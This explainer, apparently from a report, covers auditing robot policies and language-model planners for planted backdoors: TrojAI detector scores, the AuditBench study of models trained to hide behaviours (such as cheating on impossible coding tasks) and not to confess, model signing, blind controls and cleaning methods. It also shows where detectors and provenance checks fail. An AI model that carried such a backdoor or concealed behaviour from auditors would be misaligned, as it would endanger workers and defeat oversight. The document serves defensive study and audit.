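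Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop. In that time, the gap can shrink by up to about 1 metre (2.6 × 0.4). A monitor that triggers the stop when the person is a little farther away than that will prevent the collision, whether a backdoor or an ordinary mistake sent the arm that way.

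The standard is written for workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone present is a working adult. ISO states that it does not apply to service robots or household products, so the maker of a home coffee robot has to find suitable limits elsewhere.

Safety filters are a more flexible kind of limit. They sit between the policy and the motors and change a command only when it would break a rule. One common type uses a control barrier function. If h is how far the arm is outside a safety margin around an obstacle, the filter requires that

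dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant. With α at 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 60 centimetres per second when it is 30 centimetres from the margin, but at only 10 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres away. The filter replaces a forbidden command with the closest permitted one. *Your Model Already Knows* describes such filters as fast to compute and says that researchers have already placed them over VLA policies to prevent collisions.

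 *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also notes that some of them enforce rules about what objects mean as well as where they are.

Filters also have drawbacks. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that a correction can push the robot into situations that were rare in its training, where the policy may perform badly. The correction could also set off a detector like TMT, which responds to unfamiliar activity. A filter also needs the locations of obstacles, and if a learned perception module supplies them, tampering with that module could defeat the filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a filter that accepts rules in ordinary language, but this filter is itself a learned component that someone would have to audit.

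Limits on force, speed and workspace work best against violent or misdirected movement. They can reduce how hard an arm hits someone and keep it out of areas where people stand. They protect much less against hazards from what the robot is holding. A force that is harmless from a blunt gripper can cause a serious wound with a knife. When DropVLA opens the gripper, the falling object can cause damage even if the arm stays within every limit. An engineer could add a rule for that case, such as keeping the gripper closed until a wrist sensor detects that something else is supporting the load.

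Checks on force, speed and position cannot detect a wrong goal that the robot pursues within those limits. An arm that carries off the wrong box at normal speed, through space it is allowed to use, passes every check, as does one that puts medicine in the bin or pours detergent into a coffee machine. The harm depends on what the object is and what the user asked for, which these checks don't measure. The operator can still reduce the damage by keeping knives, medicine and cleaning products out of the robot's reach unless a task needs them.

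## Measuring detectors on models with planted backdoors

Nobody has found a backdoored model in real use on a robot, so researchers have to make their own to measure a detection rate. They train a batch of models, plant a backdoor in about half, and ask the auditor to identify those models without being told which they are. If the auditor flags 45 of 50 backdoored models and 3 of 50 clean ones, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 6%. Both figures describe only that batch, and whether they hold for the next model a supplier delivers depends on how closely the batch resembles it.

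### How TrojAI ran its tests

TrojAI did this on a large scale, with 19,264 models by Reese and colleagues' count. About half had backdoors, and they ranged from networks of a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion weights. The programme worked in rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. NIST, the US standards agency, released some of each round's models as a training set and usually withheld a test set and a holdout set.

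The teams building detectors never saw those hidden models. They sent their software to NIST, which ran it on machines cut off from the internet and posted each submission's status and scores on a public leaderboard, explained in NIST's *Results*. NIST withheld the test models because the programme wanted automatic detectors, and people with access might have solved some of the models by hand.

A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, so it could also tune its detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout models were a check on this. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reported that several teams had met the success criteria on the holdout models too.

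The test team set minimum standards so that detectors would not simply flag badly trained models. Each model had to do its ordinary task well enough and, in at least some rounds, its trigger had to work reliably enough. More than 28,000 models were left out because they missed these standards or were surplus. The standards make the contest fairer, but they also mean the official scores mostly measure how well detectors find backdoors that work well.

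### Two ways to score a detector

For each model, a TrojAI detector returns a probability that the model has a backdoor. TrojAI at first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is the average of

−ln(q)

where q is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. The target in early rounds was half that, 0.345, which a detector would get by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time.

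Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.9% produces a loss of 6.9, although a buyer would reject the model either way. Teams put a lot of time into adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. TrojAI eventually switched to AUC as its main score, because AUC depends only on whether backdoored models score higher than clean ones.

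AUC doesn't show how a detector performs at a particular cut-off, which an operator needs to know. Suppose detector A scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean one and scores the remaining 10% at random. Detector B's scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for clean models and one for backdoored models. Both can have an AUC of 0.95. If the cut-off allows false alarms on 5% of clean models, A catches about 90% of the backdoored models and B about 75%. If it allows only 0.1%, A still catches 90% and B catches 22%.

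### Four simulated worlds

TrojAI's four reinforcement-learning rounds are the closest it came to robots, because those networks repeatedly choose movements based on what they sense. Detectors received scores in all four rounds.

In LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square. A line of lava with one safe gap blocks the way, and the agent sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it. The trigger multiplies every number in that view by one constant and adds another. The agent then walks into the lava. To use this trigger, an attacker would have to alter the signal between the sensor and the network, which Reese and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

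Randomized LavaWorld has a more realistic trigger. The lava squares are scattered at random, and the trigger is a cross of five of them in the agent's view, a pattern that could also occur by chance. Once the agent has seen the cross, it heads for one of the lava squares that form it.

In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with an object, follows a corridor to a junction and has to remember the object so that it can turn towards a matching one. The walls are randomly coloured, and a particular pattern of colours makes the agent choose the wrong object. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent reaches either object, so a monitor that checked only the current view would detect nothing unusual at that point.

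The last world, a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, has a simulated robot with two driven wheels. The robot uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances in all directions, to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle. Several cubes wander around as bystanders. When the bystanders keep a fixed position relative to the robot, flanking or tailing it, the robot drives at the obstacle instead of the target. This is the easiest of the four triggers to imagine on a real robot, because a few people could produce it just by walking.

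| World | Test models | Detectors included | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 238 | Individual methods | 0.98–1.00 | 0.05–0.20 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.294 |

The figures for the last three worlds are averages from an analysis that omits LavaWorld, so the LavaWorld row gives the range of individual methods' scores instead. The analysis included only detectors that could process more than half of the models and had an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. Because of this selection, the averages describe only the better detectors and could not have been low.

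AUC and cross-entropy can rank detectors differently, as they did on Randomized LavaWorld. Six detectors from the Perspecta team averaged an AUC of 0.999 and a cross-entropy of 0.448. A detector from another team, PL-GIFT, had a worse AUC (0.961) but a better cross-entropy (0.356). Perspecta's detectors ranked the models almost perfectly but assigned them poor probabilities. An operator who had some models already known to be clean or backdoored could compensate for that by moving the cut-off.

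Detectors with a high AUC can still misjudge a fair number of models. The published accuracies imply that the eight Safety Gymnasium detectors misjudged about 10% of the models. In Colorful Memory the error rate was about 13%, and 12 of the 17 detectors misjudged the same agent.

Detectors were also less accurate on agents that performed their tasks well. In Safety Gymnasium, they classified 94% of models correctly when the robot's success rate in one test setting was below 98.5%, and 84% when it was higher. In Colorful Memory, they classified 95% correctly among agents with lower rewards in ordinary runs, and 85% among those with higher rewards. These comparisons involve few models, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for buyers, who will mostly be auditing robots that work well.

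The test sets were small too. If about half of the 80 Safety Gymnasium models were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms in the test could still have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as about 7%. For Colorful Memory, the limit is about 12%.

The teams had example models from the same world, an advantage that a robot auditor would lack. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* contains the 238 public training agents for LavaWorld. For Randomized LavaWorld, Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that teams would start with a single example and get more once their scores levelled off. The training set eventually grew to 222 agents.

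The agents are also tiny. A Safety Gymnasium agent takes up about a megabyte, while a VLA model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The rounds show that detectors can find backdoors in networks that act, including backdoors triggered by other agents' movements, but they provide little evidence about whether the same detectors would work on a network thousands of times larger.

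### Good scores that did not carry over

A detector can score well on its training models by memorising them. In TrojAI's February 2021 image round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to beat the round. In the submissions it examined, the test team found no sign that teams had overfitted the test set, since scores on the test models were not much better than on the holdout models.

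Hidden models from the same round are still an easy test for a detector, because the same people made all of that round's models in the same way. When the test team ran detectors from three image-classifier rounds on models from the other rounds, many did badly. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team improved with practice, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably on the December ones.

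Moving a detector between types of model is even harder. An image detector usually cannot run on a language model, and Reese and colleagues say that adapting even a successful approach to a new domain took the teams significant work. Within a domain, a model's architecture often mattered little, but training choices such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data had a significant effect. This is a problem for robots because every customer who fine-tunes a policy makes those choices differently.

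No test set can cover every combination of settings. For the February 2021 round, the researchers estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million models, of which they had analysed around 300.

The way a test team designs its backdoors can also make them too easy to find. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, language models learned to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. A model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it was given just the word "mercury", so the trigger practically announced itself. Four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC of 1.00. In the October 2024 round, a triggered model might instead answer the question correctly and then go on to advertise an invented product, in words that varied with the question. The submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6. (BAIT's much higher average presumably comes from other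 models or another version of the scanner.)

TrojAI researchers also ran existing detectors on models whose triggers had failed too often to meet the official standard for reliability.

In a round on question answering, backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs to be accepted, where 1 means that the model always gave exactly the attacker's answer. Most rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on them as on the official models, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

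The April 2024 round gave a very different result. Its official models had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time, and the researchers found 12 others whose triggers worked less often than that. The four detectors with perfect scores varied widely on these 12, and the worst did about as well as guessing. With so few models, a few errors change the AUC a lot, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The perfect scores are uncertain for the same reason, since they also came from a test set of 12 models.

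The two experiments suggest that attack success rate alone does not determine how easy a backdoor is to find. The question-answering backdoors were much weaker than the official ones but could still be detected. One possible explanation is that some language-model detectors look for an unusually confident response, which a less reliable backdoor may not produce, but the experiments did not test this. This matters for robots because triggers such as DropVLA's blue cube often fail on a real arm, so a detector's score on backdoors that nearly always work may not apply to backdoors with such triggers.

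### Auditing for behaviour nobody has described

The developers of TrojAI's detectors knew roughly what to look for. *AuditBench* (February 2026) tests a more open-ended audit, in which the auditor has to work out what is wrong with a language model. Its results are relevant mainly to planners.

The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of these behaviours are not backdoors, though some appear only under a certain condition. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gives four models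 per behaviour.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a separate language model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor ran 16 times on every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings of ordinary text, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two other tools used a second model in the same way. One used it to begin the suspect model's answers and reached 51.6%, and the other used it to make the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation and reached 53.2%. When the agent had to write the inputs for these three techniques itself, none of them did better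 than chat alone.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

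How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that harder group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat alone. A team that tested its tool only on the easier group could have reported a large improvement that disappears on the harder one.

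A good tool does not guarantee a good audit either. In one model that cheats on impossible programming tasks, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents that could use the text-continuation technique without help did not try it in two thirds of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, and a current agent might use the same tools better.

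All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, so the results include no false-alarm rate, and the success rates are not detection rates in the TrojAI sense. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An auditor who named ten possible faults in every planner would sometimes be right, but would also falsely accuse every honest supplier.

### What a robot version would need

The nearest public resource for robots is probably the Safety Gymnasium training set in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), which has 80 small simulated agents. The papers on VLA backdoors mention no equivalent for VLA models. *TrustVLA* and *TMT* report error rates over rollouts from only a few tampered policies. Running one backdoored policy 2,000 times gives a precise estimate of a detector's error rate on that policy, but the policy is still only one example from which to predict how the detector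 will do on the next backdoor.

A proper test would need many separately trained policies. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% takes about 60 clean policies with no false alarms. The backdoored policies should cover the triggers that researchers have demonstrated, including words, objects, starting poses and past actions. Their malicious behaviours should range from forcing the gripper open to competently carrying off the wrong object, and some of the backdoors should work only one time in five.

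The clean policies should have the same base model, tasks and objects as the backdoored ones, and should perform equally well. If every backdoored policy had seen blue mugs in training and no clean one had, for example, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising experience with blue mugs. It would also help to have several groups plant the backdoors independently and to keep at least one group's models out of the detector's training set. AuditBench's results suggest that a detector's score could fall sharply on models from a group whose methods it has not seen.

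NIST's arrangement of running submitted software on hidden models would also work here, with a simulator added so that detectors could run rollouts. The organisers would have to limit the number of rollouts, or the test would favour methods that need more than any operator could run. They could save a lot of training by fine-tuning one public base model many times, as many robot companies do. Reese and colleagues warn that this makes detection easier for methods that compare a model with its known base model, so a good score would apply only to auditors who have a clean copy of that base model.

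### What a flag or a pass would tell the operator

Suppose that someone builds such a test, and that a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored policies and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Suppose also that 1% of the policies on the market have a backdoor. Out of 10,000 policies, the scanner would be expected to give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
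| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

A flagged policy has a backdoor with probability 90/585, or about 15%, which is high enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation against the supplier. A policy that passes has a backdoor with probability 10/9,415, or about 0.1%, roughly a tenth of the probability before the test.

The tenfold reduction depends on the real backdoor resembling the ones in the test. If its trigger is of a kind that the scanner usually misses, a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, and the operator can't tell this from the result.

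The probability that a flagged policy has a backdoor depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure with a small test set. If the 5% came from 2 false alarms among 40 clean policies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. The probability of a backdoor would then be about 60% at the lowest rate and 5% at the highest.

Running a second scanner with the same error rates on the flagged policies would raise the probability of a backdoor from 15% to about 77% for policies that both scanners flag, if the two scanners' errors were independent. The Colorful Memory agent defeated 12 of 17 detectors, which suggests that they may not be. TrojAI's test teams found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though combining did not always help on the holdout models. An operator who wants to add a second scanner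 should therefore choose one that works on a different principle, and should test the pair together on models known to be clean or backdoored before multiplying their error rates.

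## How an audit of a robot's learned parts can be organised

Suppose a warehouse operator is about to install a robot arm for packing boxes. The integrator, the company that assembled the robot, bought a VLA base model with seven billion weights and trained a small add-on for it, using packing demonstrations from the site. A language model on a vendor's server does the planning. The operator wants the robot audited for backdoors before people start working beside it.

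Reese and colleagues advise organisations to use several safeguards together, including careful data sourcing, provenance checks and monitoring, because no single one is enough. They also recommend that a dedicated red team or certification body test any model meant for a critical system. For the packing robot, the work could go in this order:

| Step | Who does it | What they need | Main cost | Attacker it stops |
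|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the learned parts | Integrator, with the operator checking | The robot's files and network traffic | Staff time | Supplier of a part nobody thought to test |
| Trace their origin | Operator's security staff | Signatures, training data and records | Seconds per file; one training run to replace the add-on | Anyone who alters a file after its maker signs it |
| Agree access | Operator and vendors | A contract and perhaps a secure room | Legal and staff time | Vendor who would limit the audit to queries |
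| Test | Independent auditor | Weights, a simulator, the robot | Minutes to weeks | Attacker whose trigger the tests cover |
| Add blind controls | A second team | Copies of the policy | One training run per control | None directly, since this step measures the auditor |
| Report | Auditor | Complete test records | Staff time | None directly |
| Repeat after changes | Operator and auditor | Notice of every update | Part of the first audit's cost | Attacker who waits for an update |

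### Listing the parts and tracing their origin

If the operator asks which parts of the robot are learned, the integrator will probably name the policy and the planner, but there may also be an object detector, a network that checks whether a grasp succeeded, and a soft prompt that adapts the planner to warehouse work. A 20-token soft prompt for a language model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers takes up only about 160 kilobytes, so it is easy to mistake for a settings file. The operator should compare the integrator's list with the files that the robot's computers load at start-up and the outside servers they contact. The list should record each part's version, its supplier and who last trained it.

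The operator then has to check that each file is the one its maker released. Model signing does this with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model. The list can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights, and the supplier signs it with a private key. The operator recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. Hashing a 14-gigabyte policy takes about half a minute at 500 megabytes a second.

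Comparing a model file's hash with the one its developer signed can catch tampering that inspection would miss. No practical test that relies on queries can detect the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. But if someone at a model-hosting site inserted that backdoor into a file that an honest developer had already signed, the hash would no longer match, and the operator could detect the change without knowing that such backdoors exist.

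An insider could alter the model after training ends and before the company publishes it, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing it as early as possible and again at publication. It also recommends that users verify the files immediately before loading them. A supplier can also sign statements about the model, such as which process and inputs produced it or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe it.

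The chain of signatures often breaks when someone compresses the model. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller computer, such as a robot's. This produces a new file that the developer's signature does not cover. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in a format for running language models locally. An outsider could obtain the source weights and calibration data for 148 of them. None recorded the software environment that had produced the compressed file, so nobody could rebuild and check any of the files from the recorded information alone.

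Better records would solve much of this problem. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another. An integrator who compresses a policy could record these settings so that the auditor can repeat the step. The match has to be exact because legitimate rebuilds in different environments can differ slightly, and in Liu and Tsai's tests, those differences could mask random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. In the packing robot's policy, that would be 14 million weights. Their statistical check did not detect a targeted change.

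The add-on allows a stronger safeguard because it is small. The operator can look through the packing demonstrations, train a new add-on in-house with its own random numbers, and discard the integrator's file. The two files need not match, because the robot will use only the new one. This removes anything that the integrator's staff or an outside training service put into the add-on. A warehouse could not do the same for a base model trained on 100,000 hours of video.

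### Where provenance fails

If an insider tampers with the model before it is first signed, the signature will still be valid. Reese and colleagues describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute as one way to limit what insiders can do. It regularly replaces its computing environments, which undoes unauthorised changes, and restricts each user to the resources their job requires. The operator can ask the base model's developer whether it takes similar precautions but will find the answer hard to verify.

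Poisoned public data is a different problem because it can introduce a backdoor even if everyone who handles it later is honest. The developer trains on the data, signs the result and publishes accurate records, and anyone who retrains on the same data is likely to get the backdoor again. Liu and Tsai point out the same limit for compression, where rebuilding from a malicious source model gives a perfect match. Checking later downloads against hashes recorded when the developer first chose the images would reveal any image swapped by someone who had since bought an expired web domain, but not an image that was malicious from the start.

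Even good data records don't prove what a model was trained on. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches have no efficient way to cryptographically tie training data records to the resulting model. An auditor therefore has to trust the supplier's claim about which dataset it used, even if that claim is signed.

Provenance and inspection complement each other to some extent. Provenance is weak against an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples, but inspection has some chance of detecting such an attack because Kaneko's theorem rules out unlearnable triggers in this case. A more serious gap is that an insider who edits the weights before signing can insert a cryptographic backdoor and have the company sign it.

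### Access without handing over the weights

The integrator holds the policy's weights, so the auditor can examine them directly. The planner is harder to audit, because its vendor has commercial reasons to keep the weights secret and may only let the auditor query the model. Secrecy also has a security benefit, since anyone who steals the weights can search them for weaknesses.

Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access. The auditor, they say, can run any analysis that full white-box access allows, including gradient searches and fine-tuning, but cannot copy the weights. The vendor could provide this through a software interface or a secure room on its premises, with legal penalties for leaks. They also report that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance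 than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

Inspecting the model in a secure room addresses most of the reasons for secrecy, but a dishonest vendor could give the auditor a clean model and run a different one for the warehouse. The auditor should therefore compute the model's hash in the secure room, and the operator needs evidence that the server runs a model with that hash. A trusted execution environment, a type of hardware that Liu and Tsai describe, could supply this evidence by signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If the vendor refuses both inspection and such evidence, the operator can use the planner only as an untrusted part, checking its plans and limiting what the arm may do.

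### Testing from cheap to costly

The first tests take minutes. The auditor scans the downloaded files for ordinary malicious code and compares the model's structure with the published design. Testing each token on its own as a trigger word for the planner takes about five minutes at 100 requests a second, and scanning the object detector takes several minutes more.

The auditor next tests the policy in simulation. The 60-hour test of 200 objects in nine parts of the image takes six hours with ten simulators running at once. The objects should include things anyone could carry into the warehouse, such as a mug or a glove. Testing three settings for each of six joints, or 729 starting poses, adds about 24 hours of simulated time. Some trials should run many tasks in a row without a reset, in case the trigger is a pattern in the robot's past actions. The auditor uses the real arm last, mainly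 to repeat suspicious scenes with and without the suspected trigger.

If only one policy in 100 has a backdoor, this order saves little work, because nearly every audit will still include all the tests. Its main advantage is that auditors can use early results to guide later tests. If they find an unexplained file or a missing signature, they know which part to examine most closely, and the operator may decide to send the robot back before anyone spends weeks on it.

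The operator should also tell the auditor who might want to cause harm and what they would want the arm to do, such as releasing a heavy box above head height. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing without such hints.

### Blind controls in a live audit

If the auditor finds nothing, either the policy is clean or the audit missed a backdoor. Blind controls help the operator judge how likely a miss is. A second team makes copies of the policy, plants a backdoor in some of them and gives the auditor the whole set without saying which is which. TrojAI scores detectors this way, but here the test measures one auditor on the kind of model that the operator will use.

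If the auditor finds all n planted backdoors, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate d comes from

dⁿ = 0.05

d = 0.05^(1/n)

Finding three out of three planted backdoors shows only that the detection rate is at least 37%. Finding five out of five raises this bound to 55%, and finding 14 out of 14 raises it to 81%. These bounds apply to the mixture of backdoors that the second team planted, so the team should include object, pose and history triggers as well as word triggers, and some triggers that often fail.

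The controls also need clean copies of the delivered policy, given the same amount of extra training but no planted backdoor. Otherwise the auditor could recognise the backdoored copies by traces of retraining. The clean copies still inherit any backdoor the delivered policy already had, so if the auditor flags them too, the alarms may be false or may all come from the same real backdoor. An untampered policy from another source would help to tell which.

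The main objection is cost. The auditor has to examine 29 models: 14 backdoored copies, 14 clean copies and the delivered policy. At 60 hours of simulation each, this takes 1,740 hours, or about a week on ten simulators, and the 28 copies must be trained first. The operator of a single warehouse might settle for three to five planted backdoors, which would at least expose a very poor audit. The base model's developer or a public testing body could spread the cost of a larger set over many customers, although each customer's add-on would still need its own tests.

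An audit could introduce a backdoor into the warehouse if one of the controls were installed on the arm. The second team must therefore run the controls only in a simulator, keep them on separate storage, and delete them afterwards. Before the arm starts work, the operator should check that the installed policy's hash matches the delivered policy's.

### Reporting the gaps and repeating the audit

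Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods the auditor used. A bare "passed" is therefore of little use to the warehouse. A useful report might include a paragraph like this:

The auditor examined the policy's weights and ran 1,800 simulated trials with 200 objects, one at a time. These tests found three of five planted backdoors and missed the two that depended on past actions. The auditor did not test words and objects together, and had only query access to the planner. The base model's developer supplied no record of the model's training data.

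The operator can act on each of these gaps, for example by resetting the robot's action history between tasks.

Any later training produces a model that nobody has audited. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes or compresses a model, and the hashes then show which files have changed. If only the packing add-on is new, the auditor need not repeat the origin checks on the base model. But the behavioural tests must cover the base and the add-on together, because a backdoor in one may appear only when the two are combined. The tests should also cover any backdoor, such as INFUSE, that could survive the new training.

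The planner's vendor could replace the model on its server overnight, so the contract should require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The operator can also send the same requests every day and compare the answers. A difference may reveal an unannounced update, though a careful attacker would leave those answers unchanged.

### Rejecting, restricting or cleaning

When an audit finds a probable backdoor, the operator should first stop using the part and keep an unaltered copy as evidence. The operator should also tell the supplier and the base model's developer, since other customers may have the same file. The next step depends mainly on which part is affected and how easily the operator can replace it.

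An operator who rejects the add-on can replace it with little work by training another from checked demonstrations. Replacing the base model requires repeating the integration and most of the audit. The new base model must also have a different origin, since two suppliers may have built on the same tampered download.

Restricting the robot makes sense as a temporary measure, or when the audit finds a reliable shortcut that nobody seems to have planted. The operator can keep people away from the arm, reduce its speed and ban the trigger object. Banning one object is weak protection against a planted backdoor, because the same policy may respond to other objects. The operator also cannot rely on someone standing by the emergency stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops on most machines, but only as a backup to other safeguards.

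Cleaning means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works. TrojAI scored cleaning methods by a measure called fidelity,

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

where A is the attack success rate, C is clean performance, and 0 and 1 mean before and after cleaning. If cleaning lowers attack success from 98% to 10% and clean performance from 95% to 90%, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. The score can look good even though the trigger still works one time in ten.

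One TrojAI method, which corrects the network's activations, reached a fidelity of 0.97 in a test on image classifiers, compared with 0.52 for removing weights. It still left an attack success rate of 7%. The method was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and no comparable collection exists for robot policies. Another method, Selective Amnesia, trains the network on random labels so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean examples. This works without knowing the trigger, but its developers evaluated it on image and language tasks, not on robot policies.

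Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Cleaning can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

*TMT* includes a preliminary cleaning experiment on VLA policies that needs no clean model. The *TMT* researchers keep a frozen copy of the tampered policy as a teacher and run two matching simulations, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher sees only the scene without the trigger, and both simulated robots carry out its movements, so the two scenes stay matched. A second copy of the policy, the student, then learns to produce the teacher's movements in both cases. Its training minimises

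|s(o) − a|² + |s(o′) − a|²

where s is the student, o is the observation without the trigger, o′ is the matching observation with it, and a is the teacher's movement for o. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second teaches the student to ignore the trigger. The table shows how often the policies completed the original LIBERO-10 tasks.

| Backdoor | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
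|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

These are strong results for a known trigger, and ordinary performance drops only slightly. But an auditor needs the trigger to create the paired scenes, and finding it is usually the hardest part of the audit. The student also starts as a copy of the tampered policy, so it may keep a second backdoor whose trigger never appeared in training. For the packing robot, cleaning best suits a base model that the operator cannot replace quickly. The cleaned policy needs a new signature, another audit and tighter limits on the arm than an untampered policy would have.

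### What law and standards require

As of early December 2026, none of the main European rules or robot standards that apply to this warehouse explicitly requires a search for backdoors. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components. A supplier could hardly show that it meets this requirement without some check for backdoors, but the article does not prescribe a method.

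This duty no longer applies directly to machinery. A law that the European Union published in July 2026 removes machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules and has the European Commission add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these requirements must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 15 and must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The same law delays the Act's high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

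The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. A network that stops the arm when a person approaches is clearly a safety component. The packing policy's status is less certain. According to the law firm Cooley, functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no danger. A packing policy that fails could injure someone, so its supplier may struggle to use that exemption.

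The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Its section on "protection against corruption" requires manufacturers to identify and protect the software and data on which safety depends, and the machine must keep evidence of changes to its software. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the standard EN 50742 shows how to meet this requirement and concentrates on unauthorised interference from outside. That clearly covers replacing the policy's weights after installation, but it less clearly covers a backdoor that was already in the weights when the manufacturer installed them, so a duty to look for one is at most implied.

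ISO 10218:2025 covers the packing arm, which is an industrial robot, but not a robot in a home kitchen. The equipment maker IDEC lists a new cybersecurity clause in this edition, and *New ISO 10218:2025*, from the safety association WSPS, highlights cybersecurity threat assessments. A thorough assessment could include tampered weights, but one that considered only intruders on the robot's network would miss them because the integrator installed the model deliberately.

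NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, covers backdoor poisoning and tampered models, and it describes ways to detect and remove backdoors. It gives the operator and supplier a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary guidance and does not require anyone to test. For now, the operator's surest way to get an audit is to write it into the purchase contract, along with who pays for it and the right to return the robot if the supplier refuses access.
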